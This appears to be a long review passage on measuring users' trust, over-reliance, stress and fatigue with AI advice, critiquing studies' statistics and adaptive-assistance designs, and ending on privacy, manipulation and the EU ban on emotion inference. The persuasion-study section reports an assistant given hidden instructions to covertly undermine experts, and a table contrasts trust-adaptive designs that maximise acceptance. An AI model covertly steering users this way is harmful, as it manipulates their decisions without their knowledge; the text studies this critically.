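- In the ranking task, over-reliant people went back to the chatbot for each item, while less over-reliant people read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves.
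- When summarising the article, over-reliant people scrolled quickly and pasted long passages. Less over-reliant people made small edits at precise points.
- Some over-reliant people paused, questioned the chatbot's answer and then accepted it anyway.

The last pattern, though it came from only nine people, shows how a simple rule could fail. A system that treated follow-up questions as healthy scepticism would misjudge these people, who noticed that something might be wrong but let the chatbot persuade them.

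The other patterns are also ambiguous. Participants had 15 minutes for each task, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that hurry, low motivation or inexperience could produce the same actions. Copying whole paragraphs would have been efficient if the chatbot had been right, so the logs show heavy reliance, which is over-reliance only when the copied text is wrong.

The labels are also coarse. Each person had one over-reliance score per task, so a minute of careful checking by someone with a high score still counted as over-reliant. The software found 154 groups of windows, and the researchers kept the 54 in which over-reliance was similar in the training and test data. Because they used the test data to choose the groups, they had no fresh data left to confirm them. Liu and colleagues consider their data insufficient for a predictive model, so there is no accuracy figure to compare with other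 detectors'.

### Judging trust from language

People's messages to a chatbot are easy to collect, and another language model can read them. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), a language model rates a user's trust from an interaction log, using definitions of understanding, attachment and faith in the system. The users are simulated, however, so even accurate ratings would show only that the model can recognise another program's imitation of trust.

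An earlier pilot, *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025), had a language model assess how trust developed between a professor and a prospective doctoral student over five scripted conversations. The model gave plausible accounts of each person's willingness and competence, but that doesn't show it can measure trust accurately. People may also express trust in each other differently from trust in a machine. A user who types "thanks, that's perfect" might be grateful, ironic or polite. To validate this method, researchers would need messages from real users who also reported their trust or made decisions that revealed their reliance.

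### Eye movements, heart rate and skin temperature

Sun and colleagues tested whether eye movements and bodily signals reveal trust in health information. In their laboratory study, 40 people each read 12 answers to health questions. Professionals wrote some of the answers and a language model wrote the others. Each answer carried a label attributing it to a professional or an AI, and the label was sometimes false. Participants rated their trust in every answer while the researchers recorded their gaze, heartbeat, skin conductance and skin temperature.

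The researchers split the trust ratings at the median into "high" and "low", then trained models to predict which half a rating fell in. They always tested a model on a person whose data had not been used to train it. The best model used only gaze data and was right 73% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Adding the bodily signals did not improve the best score, but it did help another model that predicted the exact rating, raising the share of variation explained from 25% to 35%.

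The figure of 73% is probably somewhat too high as an estimate for new users, because it is the best of 20 results, and the best of that many is usually partly due to luck. The results came from ten types of model, each tested on two sets of signals, and the lowest was 51%.

The gaze models may also have detected something other than trust. People with higher trust looked longer at the label and moved their eyes less over the part of the screen where they entered their ratings. If the models used the second pattern, their predictions depended partly on how people filled in the trust questionnaire, which would not be on the screen in ordinary use. Trust was also strongly related to familiarity with the health question, and people probably read familiar material differently.

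Gaze can also reveal what a person will choose without showing whether they trust it. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026), eye movements predicted with 68% accuracy which of two images a person would prefer. People's gaze moved towards the chosen image about one second before they responded. A similar shift towards an AI's recommendation might show only that the person is about to select it.

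None of the bodily signals correlated significantly with trust, and they can easily mislead. For example, participants' skin was warmer when they read text by the language model, which they trusted more than text by professionals, but also when the label attributed the text to an AI, which lowered their trust. Sun and colleagues first interpret the warmer skin as a possible sign of stress, and later as a sign of less stress.

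These temperature differences may be due to chance. The researchers ran 18 tests on the bodily signals without correcting for the number of tests, and the smallest p-value was 0.022. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.003.

### Facial video and skin conductance before a decision

Shamszare and Choudhury (2025), in *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction*, tried to predict a decision several seconds in advance. Sixty people used an app for assessing attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and chose between an AI's recommendation and a human's. The researchers analysed facial expressions, small facial movements and skin conductance from six to three seconds before the decision and, separately, in the last three seconds.

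For the earlier period, a model that combined both kinds of signal correctly predicted ten of the 12 decisions in the test set, an accuracy of 83%. The person had chosen the AI in eight of the 12, so always predicting "AI" would have been right 67% of the time. With so few test decisions, the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 52% to 98%.

The paper's comparison makes the model look better than it is, because the baseline always predicts the less common choice, the human. That baseline has an accuracy of 33% and an F1 of 0. Always predicting "AI" would give an F1 of 0.80, close to the model's 0.88.

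Shamszare and Choudhury's results do not firmly support their conclusions that signs of trust appear several seconds before a decision and that combining signals improves prediction. The combined model made ten correct predictions from the earlier period and nine from the last three seconds. In the earlier period, the selected face model also made ten correct predictions without skin conductance, and three other face models made 11.

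Another problem is that Shamszare and Choudhury recorded people as trusting whichever source they chose, the AI or the human. A detector trained on these labels predicts which source someone prefers, not whether they trust the AI. Someone who trusted both but found the human's recommendation more suitable would be labelled as not trusting the AI.

### Brain activity

In *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines* (2018), Akash, Hu and colleagues trained models to detect trust from the EEG and skin conductance of 45 people. They described the result as the first trust sensor to use such measurements in real time. Later work extended the idea to other settings, such as driving (*Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, 2022).

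A more recent experiment raises doubts about what the brain signals represent. Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, had 30 participants use three music recommenders that were right 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. Each recommender predicted whether the participant would like the next song. Participants then heard ten seconds of the song and rated it. After every tenth song, they also rated their trust in the recommender.

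Participants trusted the more accurate recommenders more, with clear differences between all three. Theta activity, a slow brain rhythm measured near the front of the head, did not follow accuracy. While participants saw the prediction, theta activity was lowest for the 80% recommender, highest for the 50% one and in between for the 20% one. The difference between the 50% and 20% recommenders could be due to chance, even though participants trusted them differently.

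Theta activity may instead reflect uncertainty about what comes next. A recommender that is right half the time gives no information, while one that is wrong 80% of the time is useful to people who expect the opposite of its predictions. A learning model of the participants' expectations suggested that they had begun to do this. Pupil width was no better as a measure of trust, since it did not differ between the recommenders while people saw the prediction. However, wider pupils at that point went with higher ratings of the song that followed. Cheung and colleagues do not report how accurately these signals could classify people's trust.

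EEG signals also vary greatly from person to person, so a model that scores well on the people it was trained on may not work as well on a new user. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) surveys methods for addressing this problem, such as training a model to remove features that identify the person.

### How a test can exaggerate accuracy

Individual differences can make a poor detector look good. Suppose Anna has a slow pulse and rates every recommendation highly, while Ben has a fast pulse and gives every recommendation a low rating. If the training data includes recordings of both, a model can identify each of them by pulse and predict their usual rating almost perfectly. Because it has not learned how pulse relates to trust, it will fail on someone with a slow pulse who distrusts the recommendations.

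Researchers can prevent this by testing only on people whose data they left out of the training, as Sun and colleagues did. Splitting the recordings at random is not enough. Liu and colleagues' 60-second windows start one second apart, so two neighbouring windows from the same person share 59 seconds. If one went into the training data and the other into the test data, the model would be tested on a near copy of something it was trained on.

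Splitting ratings at the median also ignores how far apart they are. Participants in Sun and colleagues' study gave an average trust rating of about 3.7 out of 5. If the median was similar, a rating of 3.6 counted as low trust, while 3.8 and 5 both counted as high trust.

A median split also cannot show whether trust is too high, because it labels half of the ratings "high" even if everyone trusts the system less than they should. A detector of over-trust would have to compare a person's trust with how good the system is, and none of these physiological studies tested such a detector.

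Treating self-reported trust as the truth limits what a detector can reveal about decisions. The best model of exact ratings in Sun and colleagues' study explained 35% of their variation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.59. Among Küper and colleagues' dermatologists, reported trust had a correlation of about 0.24 with reliance. If a detector of the same quality were related to reliance only through reported trust, its correlation with reliance would be:

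$$0.59 \times 0.24 \approx 0.14$$

This corresponds to about 2% of the variation in reliance. Bodily signals could in principle predict behaviour better than ratings do. To find out, researchers would have to train and test models that predict decisions from those signals.

### Why most flags may be wrong

Even a detector that works equally well on new people can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose people trust an AI too much in 200 of 1,000 moments. A detector with a sensitivity of 70% would correctly flag 140 of these 200 moments. If its specificity is also 70%, it would correctly leave 560 of the other 800 moments unflagged but wrongly flag 240, so 240 of its 380 flags would be false alarms.

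| | Over-trusting | Not over-trusting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 140 | 240 | 380 |
| No flag | 60 | 560 | 620 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The detector raises 380 flags, of which 140 (37%) are correct. False alarms outnumber correct flags because moments that don't warrant a flag are four times as common as moments that do. The detector is 70% accurate, whereas a program that never raises a flag would be 80% accurate. The detector's F1 score is 0.48, about the same as that of the best of Srinivasan and Thomason's estimators.

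Flags become less reliable as over-trust becomes rarer. If over-trust occurred in only 50 of the 1,000 moments, the same detector would raise 320 flags, and 11% of them would be right. Splitting ratings at the median, as some studies do, hides this problem because it makes high and low trust equally common.

Adding a second detector and flagging only the moments that both detect could help. If the second had the same sensitivity and specificity and made its errors independently, both would flag 98 of the over-trusting moments and 72 of the others. About 58% of these joint flags would be right, but the system would miss more than half of the over-trusting moments. In practice the gain would be smaller, because one cause, such as a difficult case, can affect a person's gaze, pulse and face at the same time.

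Most correctly flagged moments would also be harmless, because the AI's advice would be right. If the AI is right 80% of the time, whether or not the person trusts it too much, only 28 of the 140 correct flags would coincide with wrong advice. Those 28 are 7% of all the flags the person would see.

### Are stress and fatigue easier to detect than trust?

Researchers can induce stress and fatigue and then confirm the effect by measuring cortisol or reaction time, so a detector can learn from labels that do not depend entirely on what people report. Researchers can also influence trust by changing an AI's accuracy, but they cannot confirm how much a person trusts it by measuring a hormone or reflex.

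Published accuracy figures are also higher for emotional states than for trust. Shamszare and Choudhury cite a system that recognised negative emotions with 93–98% accuracy from EEG, heart rate, skin conductance and skin temperature. This result is not directly comparable with the 73% for trust in health information. Negative emotion is not the same as stress, let alone fatigue, and accuracy could fall considerably with new people or milder feelings.

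The link between stress and heart rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, has firmer support. Sun and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that heart rate variability reliably decreases under stress. But it also decreases with mental effort, so a doctor carefully checking an AI's recommendation could look much like one too stressed to check it.

Mild stress is harder to detect than severe stress. In Yang, Zhu and Rau's experiment, for example, skin conductance rose reliably only with the most severe imagined emergency. A skin conductance sensor might therefore miss the ordinary stress of a busy afternoon.

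For fatigue, simple measures may work as well as sensors. The sleep-deprived German engineering students rated themselves almost twice as sleepy as they did during the day, but their reactions slowed by only about 5%. That change would be hard to notice in one person, because reaction times naturally vary. Hospital managers can also check the rota to see how long a doctor has been on duty, which doesn't require filming the doctor's face.

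Severe stress and long sleep loss are therefore probably easier to detect than trust. There is too little evidence on people using AI advice to say how accurately a system could detect milder stress or sleep loss at work. Detecting either would also not show how a person is treating the advice, since those exhausted students checked the aid's diagnoses more carefully than they did when rested.

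## Adapting advice to the user

An imperfect estimate of a person's trust or tiredness can still be useful if acting on it helps when the estimate is right and does little harm when it is wrong. For example, an assistant might wrongly classify a careful doctor as over-trusting. If it responds by adding a counter-argument to its diagnosis, the doctor loses a few seconds, but if it hides a correct diagnosis, the patient may suffer.

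### The adaptive loop

An adaptive system estimates something about the user, chooses a form of assistance and records the result, which can inform its next choice.

Designers must decide what to estimate about the user. A short questionnaire can measure a trait such as need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking) once, before the work begins, but an estimate of trust soon goes out of date. Designers must also decide what the system can vary. It might show a recommendation with the question or only after the user has answered, explain without recommending, wait for the user to ask, or offer nothing. It might also add arguments or slow the user down.

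How a system should adapt its advice depends on what counts as success. A recommendation that leads to the right answer today may teach the user nothing, so a system designed for accuracy may behave differently from one designed to build skill.

Suppose half the users of an AI over-rely on it and half use it carefully. Design A shows every recommendation at once, and design B asks for the user's own answer first. The table gives the share of correct answers.

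| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliant users | 60% | 70% |
| Careful users | 80% | 76% |
| Average | 70% | 73% |

Giving each group its better design would raise the average to 75%. But a detector will put some people in the wrong group. If it classifies a share $d$ of each group correctly, the average is:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[70d + 60(1-d)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[80d + 76(1-d)] = 68 + 7d$$

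A detector that is right 70% of the time gives 72.9%, slightly worse than giving everyone design B. To do better than that, it needs to be right more than about 71% of the time. A study that compared the adaptive system only with design A would not reveal this, because 72.9% looks like a clear improvement on design A's 70%.

### Explanations that depend on trust

Srinivasan and Thomason ran five experiments on trust-adaptive assistance, which changes what the user sees based on an estimate of their current trust. Participants solved 30 problems in a row. For each, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, gave a final answer and learned which answer was right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

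Lay people with a degree answered school science questions with two answer options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses. Working alone, the lay people were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%. The AI was simulated in all but the last experiment. It was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version for lay people that overstated its confidence. Each condition had 30 lay people or 20 doctors.

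Without any intervention, doctors accepted more wrong diagnoses when their trust was high (26%, against 8% otherwise) and rejected more correct ones when it was low (68%, against 40% otherwise).

Srinivasan and Thomason found a correlation of between 0.80 and 0.95 between trust and the average switch rate at each level of trust, far above the 0.24 between trust and reliance among Küper and colleagues' dermatologists. Much of the gap comes from the averaging, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Srinivasan and Thomason also did not assign trust at random. A doctor who finds the cases difficult may both trust the AI more and be less able to spot its mistakes.

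In the first intervention, the assistant gave a supporting explanation whenever a person's last trust rating was below 5. For a hoarse seven-year-old with a recent cold, for example, the explanation was that both signs fit acute laryngitis. In the second intervention, the assistant gave a counter-explanation whenever the rating was above 8. For the same child, the counter-explanation was that laryngitis was still more likely, but pain near the right tonsil might suggest a more local infection. The table shows the range of results across the three settings (doctors, and lay people with each version of the AI), compared with groups that never saw an explanation.

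| | Supporting explanation, low trust | Counter-explanation, high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Error it was meant to reduce | Under-reliance 13–31% lower | Over-reliance 10–23% lower |
| Under-reliance plus over-reliance | 9–38% lower | 19–36% lower |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 10–19% higher | 8–20% higher |

These figures cover only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed and trust was low or high. The gains were smaller over a whole session because the assistant made no changes most of the time.

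Other groups saw an explanation with every recommendation and benefited less. Constant supporting explanations even lowered the doctors' accuracy. GPT-4o had written a convincing case for every option, so these groups also read many persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

This comparison suggests that timing matters but doesn't prove it, because the adaptive groups also saw fewer explanations. To separate the effect of timing from the effect of number, another group would need to see the same number of explanations as the adaptive groups, but at random moments. Participants who received a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer, and some of the benefit may have come from the wait.

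In at least some settings, people apparently accepted more correct advice after reading counter-explanations of why it might be wrong. The sum of over-reliance and under-reliance fell by a larger percentage than over-reliance did, which is possible only if under-reliance fell too. The wording may explain this, because a weak objection may reassure people that the AI is right. One counter-explanation began by calling strong polarity the primary reason that water dissolves salts, then suggested that low pH "could potentially" help.

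All these results are uncertain because the groups were small. Some people rarely reported very low or very high trust, and when Srinivasan and Thomason calculated error rates for each person, most conditions had fewer than ten people with enough relevant cases. Random assignment also protects the comparisons less than usual, because explanations can change trust, and so change which moments count as low-trust in the group that received them but not in the group that didn't.

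### Combining explanations, pausing and using a real model

In a third experiment, participants saw supporting explanations when their trust was low and counter-explanations when it was high, within the same session. For both lay people and doctors, this combination produced the most accurate decisions and the lowest total of the two errors. The two kinds of explanation did not seem to interfere with each other.

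The fourth experiment tested delays without any new information, using only lay people and the science questions. When trust was low, an "AI is thinking" message appeared for ten seconds before the recommendation, but it did not help. When trust was high, people had to wait ten seconds after seeing the recommendation, and they then accepted less wrong advice. No group had to pause every time, so the experiment doesn't show whether pausing everyone, without estimating trust, would work as well.

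The last experiment replaced the simulated AI with a real language model, the small Llama 3.1 8B, and compared 30 people who had adaptive assistance with 30 who did not.

| | No intervention | Trust-adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy when trust was below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

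These differences are large, but Srinivasan and Thomason report no significance test for them. It is also unclear whether they came from adapting the advice to each user's trust. The program ran the model ten times on each question, recommended the most common answer, and took the counter-explanation from a run that gave a different answer. When all ten runs gave the same answer, there was no counter-explanation. People with high trust therefore saw a warning only when the model's answers conflicted, which is a sign that the recommendation may be wrong regardless of the user's trust. Showing the same warning to everyone might have worked as well.

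In all five experiments, people reported their trust after every decision and learned the right answer at once. An assistant would seldom have either advantage in a workplace. Without trust ratings, it would have to infer trust, which Srinivasan and Thomason's own estimators did poorly. Each false alarm would show an explanation to somebody who didn't need one, bringing the adaptive version closer to the constant explanations that lowered the doctors' accuracy.

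### Adapting to need for cognition

A system that adapts to a stable trait doesn't need to constantly update its estimate of the user. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built a system that chose the form of assistance partly according to a person's need for cognition, measured with four questions. Participants picked the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as an obese cook who wants to become more flexible.

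Reinforcement learning is a method by which a program learns which actions lead to rewards. In the offline version, it learns from records that researchers have already collected instead of experimenting on users. Buçinca and colleagues first recorded 142 people as they received four forms of assistance in a partly random order: none, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, and a recommendation on request. The program then estimated a value $Q(s,a)$ for each form of assistance $a$ in each situation $s$, and updated it after every recorded decision:

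$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma\,V(s')\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\alpha$ sets the size of each update, $V(s')$ is the value of the best form of assistance in the next situation $s'$, and $\gamma$ determines how much future rewards count. The researchers set $\gamma$ to zero for the version that aimed at accuracy, which reduces the formula to a running average. The program then chose whichever form of assistance had led to correct answers most often in similar situations.

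A situation combined the person's need for cognition (high or low), their knowledge of the task, their record on the topic, the topic itself, and whether the AI was right. That makes 64 situations, and four forms of assistance bring the number of averages to estimate to 256. The records contained about 3,400 assisted decisions, or roughly 13 for each average, so many of the estimates must have been poor.

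In experiments with 316 and 964 people, those who used the version of the system designed for accuracy nevertheless chose the right exercises more often than those who always saw a recommendation and explanation. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition were right 75% of the time, compared with 59% without help and 71% for the AI alone. In the second, people with a low need for cognition were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI.

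Most of this success probably had little to do with personality. In the experiments, the program received information on whether each AI answer was correct, and it usually withheld the wrong ones. Harvard's engineering school, however, describes the model as taking account of the AI's confidence. With only two options, a system that could tell its recommendation was wrong could also identify the right answer. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that giving the program this information is an unrealistic simplification.

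The researchers also tested whether need for cognition had shaped what the program learned. They assigned people to the high and low groups at random 1,000 times, retrained the program each time, and checked how often the two groups' policies differed as much as the real ones did. When the program aimed for accuracy, this happened in 10% of the trials, so the real difference could easily be chance. When it aimed to improve people's later answers without help, this happened in only 0.2%. Neither experiment included a version that ignored need for cognition, so neither shows that measuring the trait improved anyone's decisions.

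Even the learning benefit was inconsistent across experiments. In the first, people with a low need for cognition learned more with the version designed to improve learning than with the one designed to improve accuracy, but no more than people who always saw recommendations. In the second, the main comparison found no significant differences in learning between versions.

When advice was available on request, people with a high need for cognition asked for it 52% of the time and the others 21%. But in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people who enjoyed thinking consulted the chatbot less. Perhaps they like advice with an explanation because it gives them more to think about, while a chatbot that solves the puzzle removes the need to think. Whatever the reason, a designer can't assume that offering advice on request will affect the same kind of person the same way in every task.

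People with a low need for cognition also learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations, but they over-relied on the AI more. People can learn a true fact from an explanation and still make the wrong choice because of it. For example, "Running maximizes the intensity the person is capable of exerting" may be correct, but it is a poor reason to recommend running to someone who wants to become more flexible.

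### Learning from each person's own results

Another approach learns from a person's successes and failures instead of a questionnaire. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this with a contextual bandit, a method that tries several options to find out which works best, where the best option can depend on the case.

The program Modiste starts with no information about the user. For each new question, it looks up similar questions the person has already answered and compares the error rates with and without each form of support. Suppose somebody got one of five maths questions wrong alone, and three of five wrong with a language model's answer on the screen. The estimated error rates are 20% and 60%, so the program would tend to hide the model's answer to the next maths question. It also has to try other options now and then, in case the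 early results were bad luck.

Bhatt and colleagues tested two versions of Modiste with 80 people on two tasks. In one task, 30 people identified animals in pictures with help from a model, a summary of experts' answers, or neither. In the last ten trials, people made fewer errors with the better version than with any fixed form of support or with a common policy based on a vote among ten earlier users' policies.

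This is weaker evidence for personalisation than it seems. The researchers deliberately corrupted some pictures so that the model was useful for deer and cats, and the experts were useful for horses and frogs. That was true for every participant, so the best policy was probably much the same for everyone, and a common policy based on more than ten people might have done just as well. Each condition in this task also had only five people.

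The other task had more natural differences. Fifty people answered questions on biology, computer science, foreign policy and elementary mathematics, some with a language model's answers. Modiste did better than leaving people to work alone, but no better than always showing the model's answer. The model's answers helped most participants with nearly everything, so Modiste had little to personalise.

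In simulations based on pilot participants, the program helped people who did better with the model on some topics and worse on others. Its error rate for them came within 5 percentage points of the lowest possible, compared with 12 points for always showing the model's answer. It made no difference for people whose accuracy was the same with or without support.

The language model was from 2022 and was weak at elementary mathematics. Current models are far stronger, and the case for hiding an AI's answers from a user weakens as the AI comes to outperform that user on every topic. This kind of personalisation is most useful where the person and the AI have different strengths. It also requires feedback soon after each decision on whether the person was right, as Bhatt and colleagues note.

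### Testing users with deliberately wrong advice

In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) directly measured overreliance, the behaviour they wanted to change. They gave participants timed puzzles about medicines for sick aliens and included probe questions in which the AI deliberately gave a wrong recommendation. Participants who accepted it probably tended to rely too much on the AI.

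In their first experiment, with 147 people, two probes identified with 92% accuracy who was in the more over-reliant half. The best probes were easy puzzles in which people saw the advice after giving their own answer. Adding response times, need for cognition or openness did not improve the prediction.

The 92% is probably too high for new users. Each kind of probe went to about a quarter of the participants, so the figure for the best kind is based on fewer than 40 people. The over-reliance rate that the probes predicted covered all the questions in the first ten minutes, which seems to include the probes, so they would partly be predicting their own results. Over-reliance also changes over time. In the earlier puzzle study by Swaroop and colleagues, only about 70% of people stayed in the same half from the first ten minutes to the last ten.

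The questionnaires gave less consistent results than the probes. In the first experiment, over-reliers scored lower on need for cognition and openness. In the second, with 526 people, neither difference was significant, but over-reliers were more agreeable and less neurotic. Only the second experiment measured actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider opinions other than one's own, and over-reliers scored lower on it.

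In the second experiment, each person answered two probes, which took about six minutes, and then received one of four policies at random: the policy for their own group, the policy for the other group, a recommendation with every puzzle, or a random mix of assistance. The policy for over-reliers showed recommendations with the puzzle but hid them when the AI was wrong. The policy for everyone else nearly always showed recommendations, and asked for the person's own answer first only on easy puzzles where the AI was confident. The table shows how many percentage points each group scored above or below the AI.

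| | Over-reliers | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy for the person's own group | +3 | +5 | +4 |
| Policy for the other group | −3 | +8 | +3 |
| Recommendation always with the puzzle | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| Random mix | −10 | +9 | 0 |

Over-reliers did better with the policy personalised for them than with any other. The other participants did about equally well with every policy, and across all participants the differences between policies were not significant (p = 0.11).

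### How assistance changes the user

People who did not over-rely on the AI took 51 seconds per puzzle with the policy meant for them, but 40 with the one meant for over-reliers. Swaroop and colleagues traced this to habits people formed early. Those who received a random mix of assistance learned to verify the AI's answers, and accepted 18% of the wrong ones. Among those who moved to their personalised policy after six minutes, some verified the advice, some ignored it and some followed it without checking, and the group accepted 41% of the wrong answers.

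A program may learn that someone uses recommendations carefully, show more of them, and make that person less careful. Any system that treats a person's response to assistance as fixed has this problem. Srinivasan and Thomason raise a similar objection to Bhatt and colleagues' method, which assumes that people will keep using each form of support as they did before.

Withholding some advice can also make people rely more on the advice they do receive. In the earlier study, people without timers over-relied more on recommendations when they received them only some of the time than when they always received them. Swaroop and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind when people had timers. An assistant that withholds its doubtful recommendations might therefore lead people to trust the remaining ones too readily, including any that are wrong.

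### One good design for everyone

The four-policy experiment also makes it possible to estimate how a single design would have performed. Over-reliers with their own policy and the others with the wrong policy all received the same assistance, which hid recommendations when the AI was wrong. Over-reliers made up about 45% of participants, so giving that assistance to everyone would have produced an average of:

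$$0.45 \times 3 + 0.55 \times 8 \approx 6 \text{ points above the AI}$$

Personalisation produced about 4 points. The difference from the single design could be due to chance, but there is no sign that personalising was better. The single design would also have been quicker, at about 37 seconds per puzzle instead of 42, and would not have needed the probes, the classification or the six minutes of data collection.

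Both versions depended on knowing when the AI was wrong. A real system can only estimate its own confidence, so it would sometimes hide good advice and show bad advice. Still, the comparison suggests that adapting to each recommendation's reliability may achieve more than adapting to the user. Buçinca and colleagues' accuracy results also fit this, since withholding wrong recommendations explains most of their program's effect in both groups.

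Adapting to the person could still be better where people differ more. An over-trusting novice and an expert who has stopped reading the advice may need opposite treatment. Srinivasan and Thomason also point out that high trust may be no problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user. A better rule would compare a person's trust with how often the AI is right and how often that person is right alone.

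To find out whether adapting advice to each user helps, researchers would have to compare an adaptive system with the best single design for all users, not with a plain recommendation. If scores vary between people about as much as they did in Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, detecting a gain of two percentage points would require roughly a thousand people in each group, whereas Srinivasan and Thomason's groups had 20 or 30.

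### Systems in everyday use

This kind of adaptive advice is still mainly a subject of research. Harvard SEAS calls Buçinca's model experimental and says that decision support today typically treats every user alike.

Some products respond to a user's state. Since July 2024, European Union rules have required all new cars to have a system that warns drowsy drivers, and some chat assistants suggest a crisis line when a user's messages show signs of distress. These functions are meant to prevent harm to the user or to others on the road. A fall in crashes would be a good reason to keep drowsiness warnings, but it would not show that tired doctors make better diagnoses when an assistant adapts its explanations.

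Airport security comes closer to Swaroop and colleagues' method, because test items are mixed in with the real bags to keep some baggage screeners alert. To turn this into adaptive assistance, an airport would have to use each screener's results to adjust the help they receive. In many jobs the tests would be hard to disguise. For example, a doctor will usually know whether a patient is real.

Chat assistants can adapt to users without a formal policy, because they can answer objections and change their arguments during a conversation. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a paper on personalised advice, notes that such exchanges can lead to more appropriate reliance than a fixed explanation does, but can also increase over-reliance when the AI is wrong. Users' opinions of the advice are a poor guide to whether they are relying on it appropriately. The same paper cites research in which radiologists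 thought less of identical advice when it was labelled as coming from an AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance. A company that judged an adaptive assistant by its satisfaction ratings could therefore make people like the advice more without improving their decisions.

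## Privacy, manipulation and the law on inferring a user's state

A designer could use an estimate of a person's trust to help that person make correct decisions, or to get them to accept as many recommendations as possible, perhaps because each acceptance is a sale.

| Estimated trust | To improve decisions | To increase acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Explain why the advice may be right | Explain why the advice may be right |
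| High | Add a counter-argument or a pause | Do nothing |

The two designers do the same thing when users' trust is low. An outsider could tell them apart only by checking what they do when trust is high, which is when users are least likely to complain.

### Does tailored advice persuade more?

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested whether an assistant has more influence when it uses what it knows about a person. They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to decide on a budget for Harborview, a fictional city planning automatic flood barriers. Participants first read an assessment in which experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. They then approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

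Participants then questioned an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which had hidden instructions to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same counter-arguments with everyone. It never openly disagreed with the experts or recommended a decision, but it encouraged participants to reconsider the budget. Afterwards, they decided again and gave a new confidence rating.

Each participant used one of four versions of the assistant, assigned at random. The warm version praised their questions and used emojis. The contextualised version explained its arguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The third version did both, and the plain version did neither.

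The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only contextualisation weakened this effect by about 7 points on the 100-point scale. Adding both weakened it by 3.6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Neither warmth nor contextualisation had a detectable effect on decisions. Among participants who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60%, depending on the group, rejected it after the conversation, while 9.5% of those who had first rejected it changed to approval. Every participant talked to the assistant before deciding again, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed their minds anyway. There was also no correct decision on the budget, so the switches show influence but not over-reliance.

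The finding that tailoring backfires is fragile. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a standardised effect of 0.20 or more for either feature, but both estimates were 0.15. Both estimates were no longer significant when Yazan and colleagues controlled for the answers' length and readability, although these also changed with the assistant's style. The earlier research they review is also mixed. In one study, a personalised GPT-4 persuaded people better than humans did, but in another, with 77,000 participants, personalisation made no difference.

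Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have made participants suspect an attempt to persuade them. The assistant told participants that it was drawing on their background. A system that quietly chose its arguments according to a user's fatigue would give no such warning, but the experiment did not test one. The experiment shows more clearly that an assistant can greatly influence users without knowing anything about them.

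### Agreeable people trusted the assistant more but followed it less

More agreeable participants trusted the assistant more but were less likely to end up rejecting the budget. The standardised coefficient was −0.142, which corresponds to a drop of perhaps six percentage points for someone one standard deviation more agreeable. That estimate holds trust constant. Agreeableness also raised trust in the assistant's competence, which in turn went with more reliance, but this route was much weaker:

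$$0.137 \times 0.209 \approx 0.03$$

Following this assistant meant going against human experts. Agreeable people may have been reluctant to do that, as Yazan and colleagues suggest, so the result may not apply when the AI is the only adviser. The result could also be a false positive. The p-value was 0.032, and if none of the Big Five traits mattered, about 15% of such experiments would produce at least one result that strong.

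Conscientious people also trusted the assistant more, but they did not rely on it significantly more or less. Participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about AI thought the assistant less competent but followed it more. A company that used trust ratings to find the people most open to its influence would have missed these self-rated knowledgeable participants.

### The European ban on inferring emotions

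The European Union's AI Act prohibits selling or using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets the ban, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

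The Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data. In the AI Act, this term includes faces, voices, gait, eye movements, heartbeats, brain activity and typing rhythm, but not the content of written text. The ban also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, because the Act does not count them as emotions.

The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. Medical use means treatment with certified medical devices, and safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. An employer may not justify general stress monitoring, or checks for burnout or depression, as a health measure.

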